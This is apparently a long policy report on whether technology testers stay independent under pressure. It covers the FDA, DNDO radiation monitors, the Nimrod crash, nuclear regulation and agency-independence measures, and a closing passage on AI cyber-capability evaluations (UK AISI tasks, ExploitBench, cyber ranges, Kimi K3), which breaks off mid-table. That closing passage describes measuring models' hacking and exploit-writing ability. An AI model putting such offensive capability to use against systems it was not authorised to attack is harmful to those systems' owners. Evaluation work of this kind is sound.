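Nearly all of the FDA's senior career officials left in the first year of Trump's second term, and six people led the drug centre within a year, according to Perrone (2026) in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*. By January 2026 a fifth of the drug centre's staff had gone. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs that November, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*.

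Political appointees also took over decisions that career scientists used to make. In April 2025 FDA scientists concluded that Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine deserved broad approval for people aged 12 and over. The agency approved it more narrowly after requests from Vinay Prasad, the head of its vaccine centre, and a special assistant to the commissioner, according to a memo described by CBS News.

The clearest change was a fast-track programme that the commissioner, Marty Makary, launched in June 2025. It offered a decision within one to two months for drugs that served "national priorities", including affordability. The White House repeatedly announced price cuts by companies that then received vouchers for the programme. Perrone's sources said that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and that staff reviewers had no vote. The FDA said that the committee discussed the reviewers'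 recommendations and the relevant centre made the final decision. Perrone relied mostly on anonymous staff, but two senior officials reportedly declined to sign approvals because they doubted that the programme was legal, which suggests that the concern went beyond resentment of a new procedure.

Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, blocked a wider use of the diabetes drug Tzield that career reviewers supported. In a later memo, her successor, Michael Davis, wrote that she had repeatedly overruled them and had not documented evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). The FDA approved the wider use after she was fired. Her interference made the FDA stricter, against the interests of the company that had paid for the review, so fees can hardly explain it.

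The programme also had benefits. The FDA approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months early, including the first gene therapy for a genetic form of deafness. The scientists also kept some control, since the FDA delayed two reviews partly over safety concerns. But the same legal standard can protect patients less well if an official who hasn't studied the data decides whether a drug meets it.

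Makary resigned in May 2026. In November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme and that career scientists again oversaw the timelines of the remaining drugs, though the health department said the pilot was continuing (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Makary had created the programme without a new law or formal regulation, which made it easy to start and to drop. Also in November, the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him on the eve of a key Senate vote, so the agency still had no permanent head (Lupkin, 2026, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*).

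A less reliable FDA makes the VA's separate decision more valuable, but also harder, because the VA's doctors depend on the FDA to examine the trial data in detail. The VA may soon face another case like Spravato. After an April 2026 executive order on psychedelic treatments, the FDA gave vouchers to three companies for drugs to treat depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, which affect many veterans. If the FDA approves any of them, the VA's panel will have to decide whether to list a psychiatric drug that the President has promoted.

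## What happened where the buyer or operator tested its own equipment?

Some organisations that judge their own equipment do it badly, and at least one has done it very well. The American office that bought new radiation detectors for ports tested them in ways that made them look better than they were. Britain's defence ministry accepted a safety review that missed the key dangers in its Nimrod aircraft, and one of the aircraft caught fire in flight. But the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has developed, run and judged its own reactors since the 1950s, and outsiders know of no major reactor accident.

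### The radiation monitors

Trucks entering the United States drive between large radiation detectors called portal monitors. The older monitors can't distinguish uranium from harmless radioactive cargo such as cat litter or granite. After an alarm, the truck passes through a second monitor, and an officer from Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tries to locate and identify the source with a handheld detector.

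The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (DNDO), which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2005, wanted "advanced spectroscopic portals" that would detect radiation and identify it in one step. In July 2006 it hired three companies to develop and make them. It planned to deploy about 1,400, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*. GAO later estimated that each would cost about $822,000 over its life, compared with $308,000 for an older monitor. DNDO ran the development, the main tests and the purchase, but CBP officers would use the machines.

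In October 2006 GAO found that DNDO had based its cost-benefit analysis on the performance it expected from the monitors, not on test results. That month Congress barred full-scale purchases until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified "a significant increase in operational effectiveness". This requirement was stronger than the one for weapons, because the Secretary had to vouch for the result. However, Congress did not define the phrase, and the Secretary ran the department that was buying the monitors.

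### Why did GAO call the tests biased?

DNDO tested the monitors in Nevada in February and March 2007 to support the certificate. Speaking for GAO that September, Aloise and Rhodes (2007), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, told a House subcommittee that DNDO had used "biased test methods". They had four main objections:

- The vendors had rehearsed. In "dry runs" and "dress rehearsals", they collected data on the test materials and adjusted their software. Almost all the materials in the formal tests, and most of the combinations, were ones that the vendors had already set their monitors to identify.
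- The tests were too easy. A smuggler can hide uranium among harmless radioactive goods, but DNDO's masking materials gave off less radiation than much real cargo. National laboratory officials had pointed this out in November 2006. DNDO replied that it could not get stronger materials in time for the certification, which it had scheduled for 26 June 2007.
- DNDO left out a step when it tested the old equipment. An officer who gets an unclear reading from a handheld detector is supposed to send the data to CBP's scientists.
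- A set of supposedly blind tests was not entirely blind, because DNDO also used some of the nuclear materials to calibrate the monitors every day.

DNDO had a good answer to the third objection. In *Nuclear Smuggling Detection*, its director, Oxford (2008), told Congress that officers sent the scientists only about 3,000 readings a year, when following the procedure would have produced at least 40,000. An independent team that reviewed the tests found that if scientists resolved every unclear reading, the new monitors made no difference to the chance of missing any of 13 test objects, but if officers resolved many of them at the port, the new monitors seemed to do substantially better on nine of the 13. An operational test should reproduce what officers do, so DNDO's version was arguably more realistic. But the result also suggests that the department could have achieved some of the same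 improvement by hiring more scientists.

Secretary Michael Chertoff had commissioned the independent review. Its chairman, Thompson (2008), reported in *Nuclear Smuggling Detection* that the procedures were "not ideal" but that the team had found no evidence of biased or manipulated results. Oxford emphasised the disagreement with GAO. Senator Joe Lieberman thought the team had confirmed GAO's findings, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Says Independent Report on DNDO Confirms Earlier Findings*.

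DNDO offered the results of developmental tests as evidence of how the monitors would perform at a port, and the dispute over the word "biased" obscured this simpler problem. The team classed the tests as developmental and noted that nobody had done independent operational testing. Rehearsals are normal in a developmental test, which is meant to improve the product, but at a port nobody can rehearse with a smuggler's cargo beforehand.

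### What happened when customs officers ran the tests?

In December 2007 Congress also required the Secretary to consult the National Academy of Sciences and to issue separate certificates for the first and second inspections. The following July, DNDO, which was buying the monitors, finally agreed with CBP and the department's leaders on what a "significant increase" meant. Among other things, the new monitors had to send at least 80 percent fewer trucks with harmless radioactive cargo for a second inspection. But they only had to match the old monitors at detecting weapons material that was not masked by other radioactive material. GAO objected that this was a low bar, because DNDO had justified the programme partly on the grounds that the old monitors were poor at detecting such material.

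The tests improved. Aloise (2009), in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, reported that DNDO had barred the vendors from helping to run the 2008 tests in Nevada and that customs officers had taken part. CBP also required the monitors to run for 40 hours without new problems before they went to a port. CBP then ran three field tests, and GAO reported the results in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013).

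| Field test | What CBP found |
| --- | --- |
| January–February 2009 | The new monitors sent more trucks for a second inspection than the old ones did. CBP stopped after about two weeks. |
| July–August 2009 | After a software change, they sent about 70 percent fewer trucks, short of the required 80. Most of their referrals were false alarms for nuclear weapons material. |
| October–November 2010, second inspection only | They failed six of ten criteria. Sometimes they would not start, or could not run for a whole day. |

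In the second field test, a monitor also shut down without alerting the officer. Cargo would have entered the country unscreened if CBP had not been running its old monitors alongside the new ones.

DNDO's earlier testing at a New York terminal had suggested a much better result. Oxford told Congress that false alarms there had fallen from 1.70 percent to 0.11 or 0.12 percent, a reduction of about 93 percent. The gap between these figures and CBP's is large, though they are not strictly comparable because the software and settings changed between the tests.

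The Secretary cancelled the programme in October 2011 without issuing a certificate. According to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011), DNDO had spent roughly $230 million over five years on a programme that it had once expected to cost $2 billion to $3 billion. The certification requirement therefore probably saved a lot of money. In a later review, DNDO and CBP warned managers against becoming so committed to a programme that they overlook the first signs of trouble. They also told managers to schedule programmes by events instead of by the calendar, a lesson already evident from the Army's Sergeant York programme.

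The final decision was not very rigorous either. Officials concluded that the monitors were unsuitable partly because trucks could not keep to an average of two miles per hour at a port. When GAO asked for the supporting analysis, DNDO had none. Its acting director said that trucks could manage that speed at state weigh stations.

The user, CBP, exposed most of the practical faults. Its officers would have had to search a truck thoroughly after each false alarm for bomb material, so they had good reason to care about those alarms. They had less opportunity to notice when the equipment missed such material, because nobody could put real weapons material in cargo during the field tests. The evidence on missed uranium still had to come from Nevada.

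### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the inquiry, wrote in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. He called the deeper causes "organizational and managerial".

Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the safety of the whole Nimrod fleet. The review produced a "safety case", a documented argument that an aircraft is safe enough to fly. BAE Systems drew it up with the ministry's own Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

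The project team was responsible both for supporting the fleet and for judging whether it was safe. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) found that the resulting reorganisations "led to a dilution of the airworthiness regime" as business and financial targets took priority. A BBC report preserved by News Sniffer quotes a former officer who said that in the 1990s you had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 you had to be on top of your budget to get ahead.

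The safety judgement thus became one more task for people with other targets to meet. The project team left a relatively junior person to manage the safety case without adequate supervision, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE shared the blame with the ministry. The Independent quotes the finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". QinetiQ's independence didn't help much, since its representatives and the project team were both "lulled into a false sense of security".

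Haddon-Cave recommended a single authority to regulate airworthiness across the three services and the ministry's equipment organisation, reporting directly to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* (MAA External Audit Panel) records that the defence secretary agreed in principle, with a change concerning the body that releases aircraft into service. He accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) noted that December. The new body became the Military Aviation Authority, under a three-star officer.

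According to aviationnews.eu, the ministry wanted regulation and audit to be more independent of "those who deliver aircraft day to day to operations". The authority therefore sits outside the operators' chain of command. But it is still part of the ministry that flies the aircraft, much like the Pentagon's testing office.

A useful addition was an external audit panel. In November 2014, it included members from Britain's civil aviation and workplace safety regulators, the US Army and the French military aviation authority. The panel found that the ministry had carried out the remaining recommendations. This finding is good evidence that the ministry built what Haddon-Cave had asked for, but it is little evidence of how many accidents the authority has prevented.

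### Why did Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission?

The Atomic Energy Commission made American nuclear weapons. Under a 1954 law, it also developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*. To get the industry started, the Atomic Energy Commission shared the cost of building reactors with private companies, and it then had to judge whether those reactors were safe.

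Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) illustrates the conflict with the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that applied in 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor. The Commission's own safety advisers doubted that there was enough evidence that the reactor would be safe at the proposed site near Detroit, but the Commission issued a construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

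President Ford signed the law that split the Commission on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation, and a separate agency took over research and development, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025). That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The conflict of interest was one motive for the split, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gave more efficient management as another aim of the bill.

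NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". But the NRC is not the best judge of the split that created it, and the accident record doesn't settle the question. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The old Commission had permitted the reactor's construction, but the NRC had licensed it to operate.

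Congress has since partly reversed course. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes a 2024 law that directed the NRC to help civilian nuclear technology reach the market while protecting public health and safety. A regulator can work faster without promoting an industry, but the two are easy to confuse when politicians measure the regulator's success by the number of reactors it approves.

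### Why has Naval Reactors been an exception?

Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the Navy and the Department of Energy, kept together the roles that Congress separated for civilian nuclear power. Department of Energy (2025) describes its "total responsibility" for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The programme covers research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance, disposal, radiation safety and crew training. It is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a user should never judge its own technology, and defenders of the NSA's dual role could cite it.

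Most of the detailed evidence comes from the naval reactor programme itself, and much about the reactors is secret. Still, a serious reactor accident on an American warship would be hard to hide for decades, so the good record is probably real.

One possible explanation for Naval Reactors' record is its technical expertise. It controls the engineering and the training, so its staff can check a contractor's claims for themselves. The Nimrod team relied heavily on BAE, and NIST had nobody who really understood the NSA's elliptic curves. But a separate tester can also employ excellent engineers. The dual role itself would explain the record only if engineers learned things from building and running reactors that they could not learn from inspecting them. That is plausible, but the programme's record alone can't show it.

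The director's long tenure probably helps too. A four-star admiral normally holds the post for eight years, so a director who takes a shortcut may still be in charge when it causes trouble. A long term also makes it easier to resist a commander or shipbuilder who wants a quick answer. Hyman Rickover founded the programme and ran it for more than three decades. According to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry" but deeply respected in Congress.

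The programme is also directly responsible if a reactor fails. Its managers cannot blame a separate designer, tester or training school. A failure could kill sailors, and foreign ports might turn away American nuclear ships. DNDO's managers would not have had to operate the monitors, and the Nimrod project team did not fly on XV230.

Naval Reactors also has more separation than its list of duties suggests. The officers who command the fleet and want ships at sea do not run it, and it belongs partly to a civilian department. It does not need to win over private customers, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did, because the Navy already relies on its reactors.

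Combining the roles did not by itself make reactors safe. The Soviet navy had no outside regulator for its reactors either, and it had several fatal accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961.

### Could another agency copy it?

The director's long term is the easiest part to copy, because Congress can write one into law. Congress can also protect an agency's duties. Rickover's arrangements became an executive order in 1982, and the U.S. Code (2023) keeps that order in force "until changed by law", so a president can't reassign the programme's responsibilities by memo. But Rickover's standing in Congress was personal, and a long term would also protect a bad director.

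Technical expertise takes much longer to build. An agency needs engineers who know as much as the developer's, and it has to keep them for years. Naval Reactors has had decades to train people on a fairly small number of designs. An agency would find this harder in a field where the technology changes every few months, especially if the developers paid better.

Direct responsibility for failure may be impossible to copy, because it depends on the technology as well as the organisation. A reactor accident is obvious and harms the operator first. When a portal monitor misses a block of uranium, there is no sign of the failure, and the people who suffer may live far from the port. The same is true of a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Congress can make a director formally answerable for such failures, but the director can't be held to account if they go unnoticed.

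### How much can three cases prove?

These cases can refute some sweeping claims. Naval Reactors shows that one organisation can develop, operate and judge a dangerous technology with a good safety record. Nimrod shows that hiring an independent adviser does not guarantee independent judgement. The cases also show some of the ways testing goes wrong. For example, DNDO turned down harder test materials because of its deadline, and the laboratories' recorded warning is direct evidence of that pressure.

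These cases can't show how often self-testing fails. GAO investigated the monitors because they were expensive and controversial, and Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because 14 people had died. Nobody holds an inquiry when a buyer tests equipment properly and it works. Naval Reactors is famous partly because it is unusual, so it can't show how often self-testing succeeds either.

The effect of separation is also hard to isolate within each case. The Nimrod was an ageing aircraft, its safety case depended on a company that withheld information, and the ministry was cutting costs. A separate regulator might have missed the hot pipe too. Civilian and naval reactors differ in size, crews, owners and purposes, so comparing their safety records is not a fair test of the two ways of regulating them.

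The radiation monitor programme comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the buyer and the user both ran trials. Yet the vendors' role, the software, the criteria and the amount of scrutiny from Congress all changed between 2007 and 2010. An independent tester in 2007 could not have made the monitors work, though it might have exposed their faults two or three years earlier. Because CBP, the user, exposed those faults, the case is better evidence for taking tests away from the buyer than from the user.

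## Which protections of independence held under pressure?

The protections that lasted best were mostly ones that only a legislature could remove, such as the rule that nobody may sell a drug before the FDA approves it. Staff, leadership and the list of products under review were easier to change, usually because one official could do it. But a protection can remain in law without working, as when NIST kept all its legal powers over civilian cryptography while deferring to the NSA.

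| | DOT&E | Cryptographic validation (NIST) | FDA | Military Aviation Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | Congress gave NIST the standards; NIST set up the programme | Acts of Congress | A decision of the defence secretary |
| Who can remove the head | The President, who must tell Congress why | The President | The President | The Ministry of Defence |
| Money | Pentagon budget; each weapon's programme pays for its tests | Congress, plus fees from laboratories | Congress, plus fees from drug companies | The Ministry of Defence |
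| Gate | Full production waits for a report | Agencies may not use an uncertified module | Nobody may sell an unapproved drug | None set by Parliament |
| Power to publish | Unedited reports to Congress; an unclassified annual report | Publishes standards and certificates | Publishes approvals; advisers vote in public | Publishes its rules |
| Users outside the pressing agency | Hardly any | Civilian agencies, Canada, companies worldwide | Hospitals, doctors, patients | Hardly any |
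| Pressure | The cuts of 2025 | The NSA's influence on the standard | The Pentagon's bid of 2017; political appointees in 2025 and 2026 | Cost-cutting, before the authority existed |
| What gave way | Staff, scope, public access; Congress exempted some programmes from the gate | NIST's judgement of an algorithm | Senior staff and their control of some decisions | The earlier system's attention to airworthiness |
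| What held | The gate for other major weapons; reports to Congress | The ban on uncertified modules | The ban on unapproved drugs; the final say on military treatments | The new authority was still in place in 2014 |

The British case is the weakest evidence, because the 2014 audit of the Military Aviation Authority did not test whether the Authority could resist pressure from a defence secretary to move quickly.

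### Who has to agree to the change?

An official who wants faster approvals will probably start with whatever he can change alone. So it makes sense to rank protections by how many other people have to agree before they disappear, and by what happens if someone ignores them. From weakest to strongest:

1. Staff, contracts and acting leaders. A minister or agency head can change these by memo.
2. Scope. The tester's head can drop products that the law does not require the office to cover, and an acting head may owe the job to the person applying the pressure.
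3. Public access to reports. The law may require it, but the public has no quick way to enforce the requirement.
4. Reports to the legislature. Lawmakers notice a missing report, and they control budgets and confirmations.
5. The gate. Removing it takes a new law, and ignoring it makes the purchase or sale illegal.

DOT&E fits this ranking fairly well. Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts removed staff and contracts almost at once, and the oversight list shrank within three months. The office kept reporting to Congress, but less punctually. The statute (text on PolicyRisk) requires the annual report by 31 January, and DOT&E (2026) announced that it had submitted the latest one on 13 March, which was 41 days late. Public access fared worse, although the law also protects it.

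The ranking does not predict the order of events. Congress opened a way round the gate in December 2025, seven months before DOT&E took down the links to its old reports. Public access had also been under threat for years before Hegseth's Pentagon, under administrations of both parties. POGO warned about it in 2018 and 2022, and the August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a December 2021 press report that DOT&E would restrict information on weapons programmes.

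The office survived its first 41 years despite what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes as "ongoing efforts to neuter both the tests and the office."

At the FDA, too, the rules held up better than the staff's independence. Political appointees overruled career scientists, but companies still needed the agency's approval. The Pentagon's attempt to approve its own treatments in 2017 shows why it matters that such a change needs a vote in Congress. That requirement gave the FDA and its former commissioners a chance to object, whereas the NSA's 1989 memorandum with NIST needed only two signatures.

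### A gate can survive because it is easy to satisfy

Some rules may have survived because nobody needed to remove them. A programme needs a report from DOT&E to proceed, but even a thin report is enough. A defence secretary therefore has a reason to keep the office open but little incentive to maintain its strength.

Much of the office's influence had no legal protection because it depended on senior civilian deputies, whom Hegseth could remove without changing the statute. According to GAO findings quoted in the Warren letter, the deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, which affected how relevant the services considered it when making decisions about testing. The deputies also provided continuity when administrations and directors changed.

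GAO asked whether the director has enough authority to decide how many staff the office needs and what rank its leaders should hold. If Congress wrote minimum numbers and ranks into law, a secretary could no longer change them by memo. But Congress might set the wrong number, or leave the office with specialists in outdated weapons.

The FDA's approval requirement has a similar weakness. It stays in place whoever makes the decision, so the durability of such a rule is little evidence of good judgement by the people applying it.

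### Customers, experts and legislators

A rival explanation is that a tester keeps its independence when people outside the government need to trust it. Banks and software companies worldwide rely on NIST's standards, and a certificate nobody trusted would be useless to them. This may help explain why NIST advised against Dual_EC_DRBG within days of the newspaper reports in 2013.

But cryptographers had warned about the generator in public six years earlier, and NIST's customers had not forced a change. Customers cannot tell from a certificate whether a module has a trapdoor. DOT&E kept its main gate with almost no outside users, while the FDA, which has far more, lost most of its senior career officials. Drug companies also benefited from faster reviews, so a tester's customers may sometimes favour the pressure on it. Customers probably help a tester recover from a scandal they know about,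 but these cases do not show that customers prevent one.

Scrutiny by technical experts is another possible protection for the tester. Experts noticed most of the problems, but what happened next depended on whether they had any authority. Cryptographers described the trapdoor, the FDA's advisers rejected the evidence for Aduhelm, and DOT&E's staff told auditors what the cuts had done. The VA's doctors and pharmacists could keep Aduhelm off their formulary, while outside cryptographers could only publish papers and hope that NIST acted on them.

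Public access is more valuable than its low ranking might suggest, because experts also need information to examine. NIST did not tell the cryptographers at its 2004 workshop that the NSA had designed the generator. When DOT&E withholds its reports, outside engineers lose much of the evidence they would need to challenge the Pentagon.

The most convincing rival explanation is that Congress protects whatever gives it information. A Senate committee asked for GAO's review of the cuts at DOT&E, and the Warren letter contained 26 questions for Hegseth. This explanation partly overlaps with the ranking, because a law lasts only as long as enough legislators want to keep it. It also explains when a gate will be removed, as DOT&E's was for some programmes in December 2025, which the ranking cannot.

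However, those who want information do not always get it. GAO had made 13 recommendations that month about the Pentagon's testing policies, but the department had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the letter. GAO also told a House subcommittee in 1989 that NIST had apparently conceded too much to the NSA, but the agencies' memorandum stayed in force until 2010.

Pond's *Biased politicians and independent agencies* examines why politicians so often leave agencies alone, even though reforming one usually takes only ordinary legislation and citizens frequently lack the expertise to judge the result. Pond argues that reform carries an informational cost. For a weapons tester, that cost might be that the cuts make people doubt its next report. This would have restrained Hegseth very little, because few people outside the Pentagon and Congress base decisions on DOT&E's reports.

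### Where the ranking fails

The ranking doesn't account for the worst failure in the table, Dual_EC_DRBG, which happened without anyone having to cut NIST's staff, narrow its scope or repeal a law. The certification requirement made matters worse because it held vendors to the official elliptic-curve points.

The ranking also gives too little weight to custom. It would put the VA's advisory panel near the bottom because the panel relied mostly on the department's own directives, yet the panel resisted the President over Spravato.

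*The independence of regulatory authorities* concludes that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. These two cases fit that conclusion, since NIST deferred despite its formal independence and the VA's panel maintained its position with much less of it.

The ranking is therefore most useful for predicting what an openly hostile official will do to a tester, and much less useful when a friendly agency offers expert help. It is harder for a legislature to see that a standards committee has stopped asking questions than that a testing office has lost half its staff.

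### How do political scientists measure independence?

Four cases give only weak support for a general ranking. Selin (2015) measured the independence of 321 federal agencies and bureaus, but from the President and Congress rather than from the users of a technology. A working-paper version, *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (Selin, 2013), gives the method and every score.

Selin recorded 50 features of each agency's structure, mostly from the law that governs it, and used 27 of them in the statistical model. They include fixed terms, rules on party balance, and exemptions from review by the White House budget office. The model treats independence as a hidden quantity that the features reflect imperfectly, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to many questions. For each feature, it assumes:

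feature = *a* + *b* × independence + random error

It estimates *a* and *b* from the pattern across all agencies. If a feature usually appears with other signs of independence, *b* is large and the feature counts for more.

Each agency gets two scores. The leadership score reflects limits on who can run the agency and when the President can dismiss them. The decisions score reflects limits on political review of what the agency does. Both scores average about zero, with a standard deviation of about one.

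| Agency | Leadership | Decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 0.85 | 2.34 |
| FDA | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| NIST | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Veterans Health Administration | −0.62 | −0.28 |
| NSA | −0.74 | −0.27 |

Selin did not score DOT&E. The margins of error are also wide, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for each leadership score and 0.45 for each decisions score. NIST and the NSA are too close on the decisions scale to tell apart, and even the gap between NIST and the FDA could be noise.

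To check the scores, Selin used a survey from 2007 and 2008 in which nearly 2,400 federal executives rated political influence over their agencies' decisions from 0 to 4. Among the 86 agencies in both data sets, each extra point on the decisions score was associated with 0.26 points less White House influence, after controlling for the agency's size, its ideology and the number of congressional committees overseeing it. The leadership score had no clear association with White House influence (0.025 points, with a standard error of 0.094).

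This suggests that a tester gains more from rules against overruling its findings than from rules about who leads it. For DOT&E, the obvious example is the rule that Congress must get the same text as the Secretary. But there are several reasons for caution:

- Executives may not notice influence that works through appointments. Selin points out that a President who has installed a loyal leader has no need to intervene visibly.
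- The data come mainly from statutes. They leave out most of the directives, customs and private agreements that mattered for the VA's panel and for NIST.
- The model has no measure of a gate, of access to test data or of the number of staff.
- Some features count in a surprising direction. A duty to get outside approval raises an agency's decisions score, perhaps because Congress imposes that duty on agencies that are otherwise independent. A tester that needed its user's approval would clearly be less independent.

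Because of the last problem, the scores describe what independent agencies tend to look like, not what makes them independent. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, used a similar approach on 175 regulators worldwide. They found that how an agency's executives are appointed, a common measure of independence, was unrelated to the agency's overall formal independence.

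Selin's dissertation, *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, drew on executives' own perceptions and found that agencies with several missions put the President's demands ahead of those of Congress. If that also holds for testers, Congress took a risk in December 2025 when it gave DOT&E's director the extra duty of supporting the aims of the acquisition system.

### Can Congress still protect a tester from dismissal?

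Congress probably can't limit the President's power to fire a tester's leaders if the tester exercises executive power. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June that the President may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces competition and consumer law. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and the statute let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump had fired two of them in March 2025 because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

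The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses that power on his behalf. The Court considered the FTC's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies plainly executive. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners from at-will removal.

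The ruling made little direct difference to the three American bodies in the first table, since the President could already dismiss their heads. It matters more for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose commissioners formally have protection similar to that of the FTC's. The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now likely dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause. The nuclear commission licenses private companies' reactors, so it would be hard to argue that its power is not executive.

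The ruling also limits what Congress could copy from Naval Reactors, whose director normally serves eight years. Congress can apparently still set a long term, but the President must be able to end it early. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case on the same day, upholding the protection of its governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new testing agency would lack.

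There may be another narrow exception. The majority repeated an older distinction between enforcing the law and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. A body outside the executive departments that tested weapons and only reported to Congress might fit that description. DOT&E probably would not, because it is part of the Pentagon and approves the services' test plans. A tester that could block a private company's product would have an even weaker claim. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a tester the power to block products and barring the President from firing its head.

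It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches below the top of an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain officials appointed by department heads, and that *Slaughter* leaves the status of such limits uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees, though other precedents protect them. The existing protections did not stop Hegseth from laying off much of DOT&E's staff, because a layoff does not require any fault by the employee.

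If Selin is right that limits on review matter more than limits on dismissal, the ruling may do less damage than it seems. But a President who can fire an agency's leaders can also press them to submit their decisions for review, even where no law requires it.

Congress can still protect the work itself. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways, including Senate confirmation, mandatory procedures and rules that a commission can't act without a minimum number of members. A minimum could backfire, because a President could stop the commission's work by leaving seats empty. That would effectively silence a tester that only writes reports, but if his administration's purchases needed the commission's approval, the President would have a reason to fill the seats.

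*Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the American think tank AEI, recommends specific mandates, consistent analytical standards and stronger disclosure rules as a partial substitute for protection from dismissal. The law on live-fire testing already works this way. A President can replace the Pentagon's chief tester with someone more compliant, but testers must still fire at a vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition unless the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that there is a reason for an exception.

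## How is an AI model's hacking ability measured, and where can a tester tilt the result?

Testers measure an AI model's hacking ability by telling it to break into software or networks they control and recording how far it gets. No law or agreed standard sets the targets, the time limit, the number of attempts or the criteria for passing, so these testers have much more freedom than the Pentagon's live-fire testers. Their choices can decide the result. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that a model with a 5 percent success rate on a small computing budget might reach 30 percent on a larger one.

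### Separate tasks and simulated networks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of separate tasks. In many of UK AISI's tasks, the model must get past a system's defences to find a hidden string of characters, which makes success easy to check. The full suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

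*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests a narrower skill, writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, along with the repair for each. The benchmark divides the work into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run whatever code the attacker wants. A program checks each milestone by running the code that the model submits, so a claim of success alone earns no credit. Because the model starts with a known flaw, the benchmark does not measure how well the model finds new ones.

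A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to penetrate by itself. Benchmarks test skills in isolation, but a real attack can require dozens of steps in a row, as UK AISI points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. UK AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, up from 14 in the earlier *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

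A cyber range is closer to an operational test than a benchmark is, but the range called The Last Ones lacks the human defenders a real network would have, and it contains a planted route to the goal.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers. CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the leading American models.

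| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
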